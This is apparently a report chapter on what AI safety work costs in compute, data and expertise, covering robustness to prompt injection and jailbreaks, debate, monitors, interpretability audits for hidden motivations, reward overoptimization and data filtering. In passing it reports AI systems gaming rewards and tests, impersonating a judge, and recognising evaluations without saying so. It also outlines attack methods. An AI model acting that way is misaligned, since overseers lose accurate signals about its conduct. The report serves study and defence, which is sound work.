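A developer can also use more compute for the model's own reasoning, which gives the model more chance to notice an attack or apply a rule. Zaremba, Nitishinskaya and colleagues (2025) tested this at OpenAI in *Trading Inference-Time Compute for Adversarial Robustness*, using two early reasoning models, o1-preview and o1-mini. They had the models reason for longer without training them to resist the attacks. The attackers filled prompts with bad examples, rewrote their requests after each failure, or hid instructions in web pages. In one test, a hidden instruction told the model to reply "COMPROMISED" instead of answering the user's question. Longer reasoning cut this attack's success rate to zero in most settings.

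Forty people also tried to make o1-preview break its content rules at five levels of reasoning, without knowing which level they faced. The researchers then tried the successful prompts at the other levels.

| Reasoning level | Prompts from other levels that worked | Average attempts per success |
|---|---|---|
| 1 (lowest) | 36% | 11.0 |
| 2 | 30% | 16.8 |
| 3 | 21% | 15.6 |
| 4 | 20% | 15.9 |
| 5 (highest) | 19% | 22.6 |

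The highest level roughly doubled the attackers' work but did not stop them. For reused prompts, the last two levels used more compute but gave little more protection than the third.

More reasoning did not help when the rules were ambiguous. An attacker could hide the harmful intent of a request by asking for similar information as an educational comparison, and the model might then answer without clearly breaking its policy. Zaremba and colleagues also found a prompt that made o1-mini reason less, which made it easier to attack. At a given setting, attacks succeeded more often in the 5 per cent of cases where the model reasoned longest, apparently because it was stuck in unproductive loops. Developers can watch for unusually short or long reasoning, but long reasoning does not prove that the model is being careful.

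Two later studies found further conditions that affect whether extra reasoning makes models more robust. Wu, Xiang and colleagues (2025), in *Does More Inference-Time Compute Really Help Robustness?*, reproduced the benefit in smaller open models such as DeepSeek R1 and Qwen3, but found that more reasoning made the models less robust if attackers could see it. A developer that relies on chain-of-thought monitoring should therefore show the reasoning to its monitors and hide it from attackers. *Get RICH or Die Scaling* (2025) found that extra reasoning helps most in models that are already robust, and that training on examples of attacks increases the benefit. A little of this training may save compute every time the model is used.

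If a model reasons four times as long on every request and compute rises in proportion, it uses 300 per cent more compute. If it does so on only 2 per cent of its work, it uses 6 per cent more. Not all of this extra compute counts as safety overhead, because longer reasoning generally improves ordinary answers too.

### When supervision can keep up

Supervision can scale only if the compute needed to supervise a unit of work grows no faster than the compute needed to do that work. Otherwise the overhead h rises with every new model, and a smaller share of compute is left for useful work.

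Doubly-efficient debate comes close to meeting this condition as tasks get longer. If the work takes T steps and the debate takes T log T, the overhead grows with log T, so it doubles when a task grows from 1,000 steps to a million. But if K grows with the square root of T, the overhead grows in proportion to T log T, and long tasks quickly require too much computation to supervise.

Even if human time per debate stays constant, total human time rises with the number of debates, just as it rises with the number of alerts from monitors. In the 2023 design, however, people judge disputes only during training. Once the model is in use, the developer trusts its answer unless the critic objects, so human work doesn't have to grow with the number of users.

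The overseer also has to keep up as its opponent, the model it oversees, becomes more capable. Let m_G be how much the overseer's game rating rises for each point of general ability, and m_H the same for its opponent. To keep the success rate constant, the overseer's general ability must rise m_H/m_G times as fast as its opponent's. If each tenfold increase in compute adds the same number of points to general ability, the overseer's compute must grow in proportion to its opponent's compute raised to the power m_H/m_G. The table starts from an overhead of 20 per cent and increases the opponent's compute tenfold.

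| m_H/m_G | Growth in the overseer's compute | New overhead | Useful work left |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 3.2 times | 6% | 94% |
| 1 | 10 times | 20% | 83% |
| 1.5 | 32 times | 63% | 61% |
| 2 | 100 times | 200% | 33% |

Supervision therefore scales only if m_H/m_G is at most 1. The lines fitted by Engels and colleagues meet this condition in Mafia, Debate and Wargames but not in Backdoor Code, where the overseer's line is so flat that no practical amount of compute would keep its success rate steady. A developer in that situation would do better to restrict what untrusted code can access than to buy a larger model to review it.

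## Reading a model's internal state

In a debate, a supervisor sees only what the models write. If a model behaves well because it has recognised a test, its answer and written reasoning may not mention this. Interpretability researchers look for signs of such recognition in activations, the numbers that make up the model's internal state at each layer. A probe can detect a concept with little compute if the developer already has labelled examples of it. Finding concepts that nobody thought to look for takes far more compute, storage and skilled work.

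### From activations to features

Activations are hard to read because a model packs more concepts into them than they have numbers, so each number helps to represent many concepts. Researchers usually separate the concepts with a sparse autoencoder (SAE), a network with two layers. The encoder converts the activations x for one token into a much longer list of features, most of them zero, and the decoder tries to rebuild x from that list. Lieberum, Rajamanoharan and colleagues (2024), in *Gemma Scope*, trained their SAEs at Google DeepMind to minimise

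‖x − x̂‖² + λ × (number of active features)

where x̂ is the rebuilt version and λ is the penalty for each active feature. The penalty makes the SAE describe each token with few features, and many of these match a recognisable concept, such as an error in code.

Researchers run the model over billions of tokens and save its activations. They shuffle these so that the SAE does not learn patterns from the order of the text, then train at least one SAE for each layer they want to study. For each feature, they collect passages that activate it, label the feature by what those passages have in common, and test the label on other text.

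The table estimates the compute for Gemma 2 2B, a small open model from Google with 2.6 billion parameters. The estimates use the SAE sizes and token counts from Gemma Scope, and the usual figures of two FLOP per parameter per token to run a network and six to train it.

| Features in the SAE | Tokens | Running the model (FLOP) | Training one SAE (FLOP) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16,384 | 4 billion | 2.1e19 | 1.8e18 |
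| 65,536 | 8 billion | 4.2e19 | 1.4e19 |
| 1,048,576 | 16 billion | 8.3e19 | 4.6e20 |

Training a small sparse autoencoder (SAE) takes less compute than running the model to produce the activations it trains on, but one run of the model supplies activations for SAEs at every layer. The largest SAE has 4.8 billion parameters, almost twice as many as the model whose activations it was trained on.

### Storing the activations

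The space that activations need is

storage = tokens × layers × width × bytes per number

where width is how many numbers a layer holds per token. Gemma 2 2B has 26 layers and a width of 2,304, according to Lieberum and colleagues and *Inference and learning in sparse autoencoders as natural gradient flow* (2026). At 4 bytes per number, 8 billion tokens take 8e9 × 26 × 2,304 × 4 bytes, or 1.9 petabytes (PB, a million gigabytes). The text itself would fit in about 32 gigabytes, so the activations take 60,000 times as much space.

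Lieberum and colleagues recorded activations at three places in each layer, which brings the total for this model to almost 6 PB. The larger Gemma 2 9B needs about 110 TB for each of its 126 places, or 14 PB in total. The sum for both models is close to the 19 PB they report for 8 billion tokens.

They stored all these activations so they could train many SAEs with different settings on them. By their estimate, keeping activations on disk for 10 to 100 days typically costs at most a tenth as much as producing them again. The disks also have to be fast, because training a single SAE on Gemma 2 9B requires reading more than a gigabyte per second. The team therefore built servers that let several training jobs share each read.

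Shuffling so much data is also difficult. Anthropic's *The engineering challenges of scaling interpretability* (2024) describes a 100-terabyte dataset that took days to shuffle because every job had to read all of it. Engineers solved this by shuffling in several passes, each of which split the data into pieces 100 times smaller. Lieberum's team shuffled only within groups of about a million activations and suspected a perfect shuffle would not have helped much.

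Later work suggests that researchers can store far less. Koriagin, Balagansky and Gavrilov (2026), in *Scaling Laws for SAE Training Data*, trained SAEs on 1.28 billion activations from Llama 3.1 8B while varying how many were distinct. For an SAE with about 65,000 features, 80 million activations, each used 16 times, gave nearly the same quality as 1.28 billion distinct ones. Across their experiments, reuse typically cut storage by a factor of 8 to 64. If 80 million activations were also enough for Gemma 2 2B, its storage would shrink from 1.9 petabytes to 19 terabytes.

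Reusing stored activations cannot supply a concept that is missing from them. If a concept appears with probability p at each token, the probability that it is absent from U independent activations is (1 − p)^U. For a concept that appears once in 100 million tokens, this is 45 per cent with 80 million activations and almost zero with 8 billion. The usual quality measures would barely change if the concept were missing, but a safety team may be looking for signs of misconduct that are just as rare. The team could add text chosen to provoke that misconduct, if it knows what to look for.

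### What the largest open efforts cost

Google DeepMind has released two suites of SAEs for its open Gemma models. *Gemma Scope 2* (McDougall, Conmy and colleagues, 2025) describes the second, which covers every layer of five models with up to 27 billion parameters. Google DeepMind (2025) gives the totals for storage and parameters.

| | Gemma Scope (2024) | Gemma Scope 2 (December 2025) |
|---|---|---|
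| Models covered in full | Gemma 2 2B and 9B | Gemma 3 270M, 1B, 4B, 12B and 27B |
| Activations stored | About 22 PB | About 110 PB |
| Parameters trained | Hundreds of billions | Over 1 trillion |
| Training compute | Over 6e22 FLOP | About 5e22 FLOP (rough estimate) |
| Compared with training the models | About 14% of the two models together | About 2% of the largest model |

Lieberum and colleagues put the compute for Gemma Scope, the first suite, at over 20 per cent of GPT-3's, which was about 3.1e23 FLOP. Google trained Gemma 2 2B on 2 trillion tokens and Gemma 2 9B on 8 trillion, which by the usual rule took about 4.6e23 FLOP in total. Gemma Scope therefore used about twice as much compute as training the 2B model, but about a seventh as much as training both. The estimate for Gemma Scope 2 assumes that every parameter was trained on 8 billion tokens, as in most of the first suite.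 Training Gemma 3 27B on 14 trillion tokens took about 2.3e24 FLOP.

Following a calculation through several layers takes far more computing resources. Some concepts are spread across layers, so SAEs trained on single layers may miss them. A multi-layer version uses each feature to help rebuild the activations of later layers, but its parameter count grows with the square of the number of layers. McDougall's team used specialised code to keep the growth in computation roughly linear, but still trained all-layer versions only for the two smallest Gemma models and used four selected layers for the rest.

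Gemma Scope has more than 30 million features, too many for people to label by hand. At two minutes each, the work would take a million hours, or about 500 working years. Language models therefore do most of the labelling. In McDougall and colleagues' tests, a model reads passages that do and do not activate a feature, writes an explanation, and uses it to predict which passages in another set will activate the feature. If a model with 100 billion parameters processed 5,000 tokens per feature, labelling all 30 million would take 3e22 FLOP, about half the compute of the whole first suite. The model size and token count are illustrative.

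Labels also need checking. *Comments on Anthropic's Scaling Monosemanticity* objects to naming features after the passages that activate them most strongly. The "Golden Gate Bridge" feature in Claude 3 Sonnet, for example, mostly activates on text unrelated to the bridge. Evaluating SAEs can take more compute than training them. *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?* (2026) reports about 48 H100-hours to train a panel of SAEs and 500 to 650 to evaluate them, largely because the researchers tested many snapshots from each training run. Testing one finished SAE takes 1.5 to 3 hours.

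### Costs that return with each model

A new model family needs new activations, SAEs and labels. Google DeepMind released Gemma Scope 2 for Gemma 3, and the *Gemma 4 Technical Report* (2026) describes a successor that includes models with a different architecture. A new version of the same model takes less work. The table gives a judgement of how much of each kind of work must be repeated.

| Cost | New model family | New version of the same model | Main way to reduce it |
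|---|---|---|---|
| Producing and storing activations | All | Part | Fewer layers, or reuse of a smaller set |
| Training SAEs | All | A short retraining | Start from existing SAEs |
| Labelling features | All | Features that have changed | Label only what the question needs |
| Checking findings | All | Most | Study one behaviour |
| Software for storage and shuffling | Little | Almost none | Share tools |

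McDougall and colleagues adjusted the Gemma 3 base models' SAEs on chat data instead of training new ones from scratch for the chat versions, because earlier work had found that most features carry over. *Group-SAE* (2024) trains SAEs on groups of layers, so fewer are needed.

Sampling layers saves the most storage. Four layers of Gemma 2 2B need 0.3 PB, compared with 1.9 PB for all of them, and *Announcing Gemma Scope 2* recommends using SAEs from a subset of layers to find features linked to a behavioural trait. The risk is choosing the wrong layers. In an Anthropic experiment described below, a tool trained on a layer just before the middle of a model revealed the model's hidden motivation, while one trained on a layer two-thirds of the way through revealed only some of the resulting habits.

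### What researchers have found in frontier models

In May 2026 Anthropic published *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues, 2026), which describes a method for translating activations into sentences instead of features. The method uses two copies of the model under study. One writes a description of an activation, and the other tries to rebuild the activation from the description alone. Reinforcement learning rewards descriptions that lead to an accurate rebuild.

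Training this pair on Gemma 3 27B took 1.5 days on 16 H100s, or 576 H100-hours, after some preparatory training. Training Gemma would take about 1.6 million H100-hours if the H100s ran at 40 per cent of their top speed, some 2,700 times as many. But each pair reads only one layer, and using it takes far more compute than using an SAE. The first copy is as large as the original model and writes about 500 tokens for each activation, so reading the activation at every token would add at least 50,000 per cent to the compute. Reading only 50 tokens of a 128,000-token transcript would add about 20 per cent.

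Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) reports signs that Claude Opus 4.6 recognised it was being tested in 16 per cent of transcripts from a test of destructive coding actions, although the model never wrote that it suspected this. The rate was 26 per cent on a popular coding benchmark and under 1 per cent in real use. The rate fell or stayed the same when researchers made the test prompts more realistic, which suggests that the method detects something real. However, the researchers sampled 50 tokens per transcript, and sampling can miss signs that appear in only a small part of a transcript. In a blackmail test, the model's own text mentioned the suspicion more often than the sampled descriptions of its internal state did.

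The method also helped explain why an early version of Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English prompts in Russian. The descriptions showed that the model represented the user as a Russian speaker well before it wrote any Russian. This led researchers to training examples with translated prompts and untranslated answers.

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues then tested whether AI auditors could find the hidden motivation of a model that researchers had trained to misbehave. When auditors could not see the training data, they succeeded 12 to 15 per cent of the time with the new method and less than 3 per cent without the method, even with other interpretability tools. SAEs did not reliably help in any version of the test. When auditors could search only the pre-training data, which contained documents describing the motivation, a simple text search worked well and the new method added nothing.

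It is hard to say what share of a frontier model's behaviour this work explains. The rebuilt activations capture 60 to 80 per cent of the variation in the original activations at a single layer, but that figure does not measure behaviour. Lieberum and colleagues suggest that even a small error in the activations passed between layers can noticeably worsen a model's predictions.

*Circuit Tracing* comes closer to measuring behaviour. It replaces parts of a model with interpretable substitutes and maps the steps that lead to an answer. In 2025 its developers reported that it gave them satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and that understanding even a short prompt took them a few hours.

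A July 2026 Anthropic paper, *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, suggests why text descriptions may leave much out. According to MindBlog's *Do Language Models Have a Global Workspace?* (2026), the paper identifies a set of internal representations that a model can report and reason with, while most processing happens outside that set. A model might therefore be unable to describe a hidden trigger for misconduct.

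### Whether compute is the limit

Compute limits how completely researchers can read a model's internal state. In *Scaling Monosemanticity*, Templeton, Conerly and colleagues (2024) trained sparse autoencoders (SAEs) on one middle layer of Claude 3 Sonnet. Their results kept improving as they used more compute, and rarer concepts needed larger SAEs.

A rough formula shows what covering every layer would take. A conventional model with L layers of width d has about 12Ld² parameters, and SAEs with D features on every layer have 2LdD. If the SAEs train on t tokens and the model on T, then

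SAE compute / model compute = (D / 6d) × (t / T)

Anthropic's largest sparse autoencoder (SAE) had 34 million features. Training SAEs of that size on every layer of a hypothetical model with a width of 10,000, using a thousandth of the model's training tokens, would take 56 per cent as much compute as training the model itself. SAEs with 16,384 features would take about 0.03 per cent.

Larger SAEs bring diminishing returns, though. In the 34-million-feature SAE, 65 per cent of the features never activated in a sample of 10 million tokens, against about 2 per cent in the one-million-feature version. Making the SAE 32 times larger therefore produced only about 11 times as many active features. Koriagin and colleagues estimate that SAEs of their type would explain at most 76 per cent of the variation in a layer of Llama, however many features and activations they used. That limit would change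 if each token could use more features.

There is a stronger case that methods limit this work more than compute does. Anthropic had enough compute to give its auditors SAEs, but these did not help. Researchers also lack an agreed measure of SAE quality, as both Gemma Scope papers acknowledge, so they cannot be sure that more compute produces better SAEs. The new text descriptions sometimes contain invented details, and further training did not make this less frequent. Small studies also need little hardware. *Does higher interpretability imply better utility?* (2025) reports training 30 SAEs on Gemma 2 9B in 60 hours on two Nvidia A800s.

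Skilled people are scarce too. In 2024 Anthropic's interpretability team had 18 members, and the company expected engineering to be one of the main bottlenecks. AI auditors can now do some of the interpretation, which reduces the need for people but increases the need for compute. If ten audits each had an independent 13 per cent chance of finding a hidden motivation, at least one would succeed 75 per cent of the time. Real audits share tools and blind spots, so the gain from running ten would be smaller. The ten reports might also contradict each other, and experts would have to test each explanation by another method before acting on it.

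## Data for alignment training

Alignment training also depends on experts, because a model can learn what people want only from examples or from someone's judgement of its answers. Developers use three kinds of data. During pre-training, a model learns language and facts from general text, mostly from the web. Human judgements, usually choices between two answers, show how people want the model to behave. Developers also use examples of failures, such as records of an agent exceeding its permissions, to train models and filters to recognise what they should prevent.

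### How much text is left

*Will we run out of data?* (Villalobos, Ho and colleagues, 2024), a paper from Epoch AI, estimated that the stock of public human text is equivalent to about 300 trillion training tokens, with a 90 per cent range of 100 trillion to 1,000 trillion. If datasets keep growing as they have, developers will run out of it between 2026 and 2032, with a central estimate of 2028.

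In the full paper, first posted in 2022 and since rewritten, Villalobos and colleagues started from Google's index of about 250 billion web pages. At 7,000 bytes of plain text per page and 4 bytes per token, the index holds roughly 440 trillion tokens. Their estimate, which allows for uncertainty in each number, is 510 trillion. They judged that developers can use 10 to 40 per cent of this text without making a model noticeably worse, and that training on it repeatedly has the same effect as having three to five times as much text. A fifth of 510 trillion, multiplied by four to account for repeated training, is about 400 trillion. The largest datasets in 2024 held about 10 trillion tokens and were growing 2.4-fold a year, so at that rate they would reach 400 trillion in a little over four years.

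The 2022 version of the paper projected that high-quality text would run out by 2024. Villalobos and colleagues revised the date after other researchers showed that carefully filtered web pages can train a better model than books and scientific papers, and that a model can train on the same text several times with little loss in performance. Epoch AI's site still gave the 300 trillion figure in May 2026. According to Data Stewards, a blog on data policy, the AI Index Report 2026 repeats the range of 2026 to 2032.

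Developers would run out of training text sooner if they trained models to save on inference. For a given amount of training compute, a conventional model does best with about 20 training tokens per parameter. A smaller model trained on more text costs less to run, so developers often go well past that ratio. Llama 3 70B used ten times as many tokens per parameter. If developers trained models at five times the ratio, they would use up the text by 2027.

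A developer that runs short of text can use more compute instead. It can train a larger model on the same text, which Villalobos and colleagues estimate is worth up to a hundredfold increase in training compute before the gains level off. It can also use reinforcement learning or generated text.

Compute is a poorer substitute for human judgements than for web text. A web page is useful to any model that trains on it, but a judgement is about particular answers, and the next model will give different ones. Training repeatedly on the same judgements also helps less. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, trained reward models on the same 2,000 comparisons four times and saw no improvement, whereas 8,000 different comparisons made the reward models substantially better. Their reward models only began to improve at about 2,000 comparisons, so repetition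 may help more with larger datasets.

### How a weak reward model limits training

In reinforcement learning from human feedback, annotators read two answers to the same prompt and choose the better one. From these choices the developer trains a reward model, which gives each answer a score r. The training fits the scores so that the probability of a person preferring answer A to answer B is

p = 1 / (1 + e^−(r_A − r_B))

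This is the Elo formula from the section on supervision, in different units. The developer then trains the main model to get high scores. Developers use the reward model because it can score millions of answers that no person will read, but its scores only estimate what people would say. As training moves the main model towards answers unlike those the annotators compared, a high score becomes more likely to reflect a mistake by the reward model.

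Gao and colleagues measured this effect at OpenAI. Paying people for all the measurements they needed would have been too expensive, so they used a reward model with 6 billion parameters in place of human judges. They trained smaller reward models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters, on up to 90,000 comparisons labelled by the large one. Then they optimised a language model against each small reward model and used the large one to measure the "true" reward.

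They optimised using RL and best-of-n sampling, in which the language model writes n answers and the small reward model picks one. To compare runs, they measured how far optimisation had moved the model from its starting point. This distance, d, is the square root of the KL divergence, which is the average, over the optimised model's answers, of the logarithm of how many times more likely each answer has become. For best-of-n, the KL divergence is log n − (n − 1)/n.

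The true reward R followed these formulas:

Best-of-n: R(d) = d(α − βd)

RL: R(d) = d(α − β log d)

Here α sets how fast true reward rises at first, and β sets how fast the reward model's errors offset that rise. Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-n formula after seeing results for up to 1,000 answers, and it then correctly predicted the results for up to 60,000.

The best-of-n curve has slope α − 2βd, so it peaks at d = α/(2β), where the true reward is α²/(4β). At twice that distance, the gain has fallen to zero. The same method puts the RL peak at d = e^(α/β − 1). The table applies the best-of-n formula with α set to 1. The values of α and β are illustrative, and the reward is in standard deviations of the true score.

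| β | Best distance d | KL divergence | Answers to sample (n) | True reward at the peak |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 2.0 | 4.0 | 150 | 1.00 |
| 0.20 | 2.5 | 6.3 | 1,400 | 1.25 |
| 0.16 | 3.1 | 9.8 | 47,000 | 1.56 |

A developer with only the small reward model cannot detect this peak, because that model's score keeps rising after the true reward starts to fall. With β at 0.20, a model optimized to d = 5 is no better than the one it started from. In the last row, a better reward model raises the best achievable reward by a quarter, but the developer has to sample about 34 times as many answers to reach it.

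Larger reward models had a lower β in both methods, so the true reward peaked higher and after more optimization. In RL, α was nearly the same for every size. More data also raised the true reward, but only above about 2,000 comparisons. Below that, reward models of every size did little better than chance. Gao and colleagues found no simple formula for how α and β change with the amount of data.

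A larger main model did not lift the cap. The researchers compared models with 1.2 and 6 billion parameters. The larger one started with better answers but gained less from optimisation, and it peaked at almost the same distance from its starting point. A KL penalty, which developers often add to keep a model close to its starting point, only had the effect of stopping training earlier.

Fresh judgements should help more. If the developer collects new comparisons and retrains the reward model k times on the way to distance d, the RL formula gains the term βd log k, assuming that α and β stay the same in every round. Each doubling of the number of rounds then adds the same amount of reward, so each further round adds less reward but takes no less work from the annotators.

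These formulas probably understate the danger with current models. Gao and colleagues thought their models were too weak to manipulate a reward model deliberately, and warned that the formulas may fail for models that can. In a Google DeepMind training run without a critic, a Gemini model learned to impersonate its judge, which is a step toward such manipulation. Gao and colleagues also treated the large reward model as always right, but real annotators sometimes choose an answer that only looks good. In an early experiment with human feedback, a robotic hand learned to place itself so that it only appeared to grasp a ball.

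### What later research confirmed and revised

*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) tested methods that train the main model directly on people's choices, with no separate reward model. The true reward, here estimated by GPT-4, still rose and then fell. The RL formula fitted it well, but a formula quadratic in d, like the one for best-of-n, fitted about equally well, so the rise and fall is better established than the curve's exact shape.

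Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, supplied the missing formula for data. They treated an answer's quality as a random number that a developer can learn about only through M comparisons, and proved that the achievable gain grows roughly as

√min(log M, K)

where K is the KL divergence the developer allows. If K is much below log M, the developer has stopped before using everything the comparisons can teach. If K is much above it, the comparisons can no longer guide the training and the model may start to exploit errors.

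For best-of-n sampling, K is about log n − 1, so n should grow in proportion to M to keep K in step with log M. A developer that doubles the number of answers it samples without also doubling its comparisons uses more compute for little or no gain. This makes judgements a binding constraint in the sense used in the first section.

Aouad and colleagues tested the formula with a 70-billion-parameter reward model in place of people. They trained smaller reward models on 600 to 300,000 comparisons and measured the best gain from sampling up to 8,192 answers. For the smallest reward model, √log M explained 99.2 per cent of the variation in this gain, compared with 80 per cent for √M and 57 per cent for M. The fit with log M was almost as good, at 99.0 per cent, though √log M fitted the larger reward models better when the labels had no noise.

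Returns diminish quickly whether the gain is proportional to √log M or to log M. Going from M = 100,000 comparisons to a million raises the gain by about 10 per cent in the first case and 20 per cent in the second. A million is beyond the tested range, and nobody has yet checked the formula with human annotators. The formula also assumes that the developer chooses what to compare in advance. A developer that instead picks the comparisons where its reward model's predictions are least certain might learn more from each.

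### The price and supply of expert judgements

General judgements are easy to buy. In early December 2026, the job board AITraining.jobs reported a median advertised rate of $50 an hour for work that trains AI, with typical pay between $35 and $150 (*AI Training Jobs & Remote AI Trainer Jobs*).

Experts cost more. Mercor, a San Francisco company that recruits specialists for AI developers, pays $111 an hour on average, according to Dagens PS's *Så mycket tjänar läkare och jurister på att träna AI*. It advertises $110 to $250 an hour for doctors and $60 to $150 for lawyers. A few adverts offer much more. PYMNTS's *AI Labs Pay Lawyers $400 an Hour to Train Models* (2026) reports that recruiters advertise $400 an hour for attorneys. Al Bayan's *الراتب 1000 دولار في الساعة.. لماذا يخشى أصحاب هذه الوظائف من المستقبل؟* mentions up to $1,000 for partners in venture capital firms, but puts Mercor's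 average at about $105.

There is also no single market price. For work in law, medicine and finance open to Americans, AITraining.jobs' *The AI Training Rate Card* found a median of $300 an hour at one company and $24 at another on the same day. The work and the required qualifications probably differ, so a high rate alone is weak evidence of a shortage.

The table shows the estimated cost of 100,000 comparisons. The estimate uses rates from Dagens PS and PYMNTS, an assumed time per comparison, and a working year of 2,000 hours.

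| Annotator | Rate per hour | Time per comparison | Cost | Working years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average AI trainer | $31 | 5 minutes | $260,000 | 4 |
| Average Mercor expert | $111 | 30 minutes | $5.6 million | 25 |
| Attorney at the advertised rate | $400 | 1 hour | $40 million | 50 |

At Mercor's average rate of $111 an hour, going from 100,000 comparisons to a million would cost another $50 million and take another 225 person-years of work, for the gain of 10 to 20 per cent calculated above. A frontier developer could afford this. Mercor says it pays its experts over $4 million a day, which buys about 36,000 hours of work. Over a year, these payments come to about $1.5 billion, a tenth of what Anthropic agreed to pay annually for xAI's chips.

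AI developers have more trouble finding suitable experts than paying them. Mercor's chief executive, Brendan Foody, told Fast Company that developers want three to four times as much expert work as his company can supply. He has an interest in saying so, but the claim is plausible for narrow specialities. A developer that wants judgements on dangerous virology cannot substitute experts from other fields, and it may need the same few virologists to set human baselines for its tests.

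The required expertise also rises as models improve. Experts for these companies often write problems hard enough to make a model fail, then correct its answer. Bogdan Grechuk, a mathematician at the University of Leicester, writes problems he is convinced no model will solve for two years, but the latest ChatGPT answered one in half an hour. Al Bayan reports that demand for a speciality falls once models have learned it. The shortage then moves to work that fewer people can judge.

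### AI feedback under written principles

A developer can have a model make the comparisons. Anthropic introduced a well-known version of this method, Constitutional AI, in 2022. People write a list of principles, such as a preference for the less harmful answer. A model criticises and rewrites its own answers to fit the principles, and is then trained on the revisions. Next, a model uses the principles to choose between pairs of answers, and its choices are used to train the reward model for RL.

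Using a model to compare answers costs far less than paying people to do it. Suppose a judge model with 100 billion parameters reads two answers of 1,000 tokens each. At the usual estimate of two FLOP per parameter per token, it needs 4e14 FLOP, or about one second on an H100 running at 40 per cent of its top speed. A million comparisons would take about 280 chip-hours, or $1,400 at an assumed $5 an hour. If people were paid $50 an hour and took five minutes per comparison, the same work would cost $4.2 million. A judge model that reasons at length before choosing would need several times more compute but would still be far cheaper than people.

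People still have to write the principles, decide which one takes priority when two conflict, and check a sample of the judge's verdicts. Mistakes in the wording of the principles affect every comparison, as do the judge's biases, such as favoring long answers. These shared errors are worse than random ones. When Aouad and colleagues added random noise that reversed a third of their labels, the gain still grew in the same way, because random errors partly cancel out over many comparisons. Shared biases do not cancel out, and the reward model learns them as if they were human preferences. Debate can expose some of a judge's errors, but it requires the additional compute described earlier.

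AI feedback can also enter a dataset by accident. Mint's *Job seekers find a new source of income* reports that Mercor has caught some contractors using AI to critique the AI, and that it requires time-tracking software partly for this reason. A developer that pays experts for independent human judgements may be getting judgements from another model instead.

### Tasks that a program can check

For mathematics and programming, a developer can replace the reward model with a program that compares the answer with a known solution or runs tests on the code. The program can then grade any number of attempts at the same problem, as it did in training DeepSeek R1.

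People still have to write the problems, solutions and tests. If a test is incomplete, RL will reward any program that passes it, including one that detects the test and returns the expected output without solving the problem. More compute makes this worse because the model makes more attempts and finds more of these shortcuts.

A program can also check whether an agent followed some safety rules, such as not writing to a forbidden file or not contacting an address outside its permitted list. It cannot easily tell whether an answer was honest or whether an agent's plan served the user's purpose. Heavy training on tasks that a program can check therefore improves a model's skills faster than it improves the behaviour that only people can judge.

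### Synthetic examples of failure

Serious misconduct is rare, so developers have few examples of it to train on. In the monitoring section's example, a serious case occurred about once every five days. At that rate, a developer would need almost 14 years to collect 1,000 cases, even if its monitors caught every one.

Developers therefore ask models to write examples, or place models in staged situations that tempt them to misbehave. People must describe the failure they have in mind and check that the examples resemble it. The main risk is that all the examples share some feature that real cases lack, such as a tidy style or an obvious villain. A classifier trained on them may learn to detect that feature and miss real cases.

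In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) tried to minimize a model's knowledge of biological threats by training it on false information. They used Claude 3.7 Sonnet to rewrite a collection of biology papers in two ways, one with errors that only an expert would notice and one with drastic changes. Training on the rewritten papers worked no better than removing the dangerous text, and it often raised the model's score on questions about biological threats. The researchers suspect that the false papers still taught the model enough biological vocabulary to guess answers. They also generated the papers one at a time, so the errors were not consistent with one another and did not teach the model a coherent false belief.

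### Filtering dangerous text when text is scarce

Removing dangerous text worked better. O'Brien and colleagues, mainly from the research group EleutherAI and the UK AI Security Institute, trained several 6.9-billion-parameter models from scratch on 550 billion tokens each. They varied how much text about dual-use biology, which has both peaceful and harmful applications, they removed from the training data.

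Their filter had two stages, like the monitors described earlier. A program first searched each document for terms such as "pathogen", from a list that a language model had drawn up. About 92 per cent of documents contained fewer than two of these terms and passed. The researchers used a small classifier, trained partly on documents labelled by experts, to choose which of the rest to remove. The strictest version had no classifier and removed every document with two or more terms, which amounted to 8.42 per cent of the pre-training set.

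The classifier used 0.83 per cent as much compute as training the model. That share would be lower for a frontier model, because the filter's work depends on the amount of text, not the size of the model. Filtering took a larger share of chip time. The whole run occupied 80 H100s for a day and a half, or 2,880 chip-hours, while training one of the models would take about 16,000 chip-hours if the chips ran at 40 per cent of their top speed. The keyword search runs on ordinary processors, so a developer could avoid much of this H100 time by running the search on other machines.

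Filtering had no visible effect on the models' other abilities, and it was hard to undo. Anyone with a copy of a model's weights can train it further on dangerous text. Earlier safeguards, which developers add after pre-training, typically failed within a few hundred steps of such training. The filtered models withstood 10,000 steps of it, on about 300 million tokens. Further training on ordinary Wikipedia text quickly broke one of the best earlier safeguards but did not affect the filtered models.

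In this case a shortage of data helps the defender. The attack took 17 hours on two H200 chips, so limits on compute would not stop it. But it used text from a research project that had spent over $200,000 on its datasets and tests, and a malicious group would have to find or write something similar.

But the models were small, and the tests used multiple-choice and similar questions about harmless facts related to biological weapons. The filtered models could also still use dangerous information when it appeared in the prompt, which matters for any agent that can search the web. A second safeguard, which disrupts the model's internal state on dangerous topics, prevented this, but no combination of defences held when attackers both trained the model further and put dangerous information in the prompt.

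Filtering makes training text run out only slightly sooner. If a filter removes 8.42 per cent of all text and datasets grow 2.4-fold a year, the text runs out about five weeks earlier. Five such filters for different topics, with no overlap, would bring the date forward by about seven and a half months. The loss is more serious within a field, since the removed documents include much of the biology that a model needs to help with vaccines. Better classifiers reduce this loss. In the last stage of pre-training, which uses selected high-quality text, the classifier cut the share of documents removed from 9.4 to 5 per cent. The researchers replaced the removed documents with others that contained listed terms but that the classifier had cleared.

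A developer can also keep the removed text in a separate database and let only trusted users' models search it. A model can use information in its prompt without having learned it in training, which is otherwise a weakness of removing the text but is useful here.

O'Brien and colleagues noted in August 2025 that several frontier developers had mentioned filtering their pre-training data, but none had given precise details of what they removed, how much, or how well it worked.

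Filtering also seems to work better for removing knowledge than for shaping conduct. Other researchers who removed toxic text from training data found that their models were sometimes easier to trick into harmful answers. O'Brien and colleagues suggest that explaining how to alter a virus requires precise facts found in only a few documents, while being abusive or attempting a harmful request does not. To shape conduct, developers still have to show a model examples of bad behaviour and have someone judge its answers.

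## Testing models before and after release

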